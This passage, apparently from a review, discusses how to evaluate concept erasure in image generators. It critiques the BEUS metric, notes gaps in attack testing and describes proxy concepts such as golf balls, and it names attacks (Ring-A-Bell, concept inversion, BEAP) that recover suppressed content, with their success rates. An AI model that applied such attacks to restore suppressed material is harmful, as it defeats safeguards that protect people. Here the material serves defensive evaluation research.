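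Some researchers would prefer one number. Saha and colleagues propose the Balanced Erasure Utility Score, or BEUS, which is the harmonic mean of a robustness score $A$ and a quality score $F$:

$$\text{BEUS} = \frac{2AF}{A+F}, \qquad A = 1-\frac{\text{ASR}}{100}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{1+\ln(1+\text{FID})},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate in percent. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it rises whenever one measure improves and the other stays the same. The harmonic mean is meant to penalise a method that does well on one side and badly on the other.

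The BEUS penalty for weak robustness is small. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of about 14.2 in the tests. An edited model with that FID scores 0.42 if no attack succeeds and 0.35 if half of them do. A model that resists every attack also scores 0.35 if its FID is about 40. Failing against half of all attacks therefore lowers the score as much as a rise in FID from 14 to 40, a weighting few developers would choose deliberately. The scale is also misleading, since no model can score much above 0.42 without a better FID than the unedited model.

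BEUS also depends on the choice of attack. Based on the published rates for nudity, AdvUnlearn scores about 0.41 under Ring-A-Bell and 0.29 under concept inversion. The FID used in BEUS comes from 5,000 captions of everyday photographs, so a model could lose a neighbouring concept, such as donkeys, entirely and keep almost the same score. Saha and colleagues test neighbours separately, but BEUS does not include those results. The score may help to sort a long list of methods, provided that the separate results appear next to it.

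### What published studies usually leave out

Most papers on suppression now include some attack, which improves on testing only the target's name. Shi and colleagues report one, Ring-A-Bell. *VisualErase* lists seven, including one that uses no text, and Farashah and colleagues use three published attacks and white-box tests. *M-ErasureBench* widened the range of inputs further. But other researchers designed most of these attacks for earlier models.

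Researchers most often skip redesigning the attack, although this step probably matters most. They also rarely try combined or successive prompts on a suppressed model. Few papers compare a repeated search with an equal number of plain requests, or give the judge's error rates for each model.

Tests are often incomplete partly because skilled attackers and many labelled pictures are expensive, and because a successful attack may make the paper harder to publish. Other omissions are easy to fix, such as not stating whether a success rate is per image or per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that readers can seldom correct the figures later without detailed records. If developers save every prompt, starting noise, refusal and verdict, others can recalculate the rates in whatever unit they need.

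### When the target is illegal to generate

Developers cannot lawfully produce some of the content they most want to suppress, even in a test. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including artificial ones, and a research purpose may be no defence. An automated search would be especially dangerous because it produces illegal images whenever it succeeds. Developers need legal advice before designing any such test, and deleting the images afterwards might not make it lawful.

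Lawful tests can do harm too. Reviewers may have to look at disturbing pictures for hours, and a test on a real person's likeness can create the images that person wanted to prevent. Published attacks can help people misuse a model. Komaei Koma and colleagues left some details of BEAP out of their paper and planned to restrict access to explicit results.

Developers can test a suppression method without generating anything objectionable by using a proxy concept. They suppress something harmless by the same method and let the attackers try to recover it. Komaei Koma and colleagues did this with golf balls. A model suppressed with Receler generated none for 50 prompts that named them, but the BEAP attack recovered them for 92%, which is clear evidence of a weakness.

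A proxy is less reliable for predicting rates. Without an attack, UCE left nudity in 6% of images and golf balls in 88%, while Receler left nudity in 26% and golf balls in none. A developer relying on the golf-ball results would have picked Receler, which was worse at suppressing nudity in ordinary use. The reversal is large enough to take seriously even though the two tests used different prompts and detectors.

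Several proxy concepts are better than one, and they should resemble the real target in structure. "Golf ball" is a poor proxy for violence because a golf ball has one typical appearance and violence has many. "Vehicle" would be closer. If the real target is a forbidden combination of permitted things, the developer could suppress "a zebra in a kitchen" and require that the model still generate zebras and kitchens separately.
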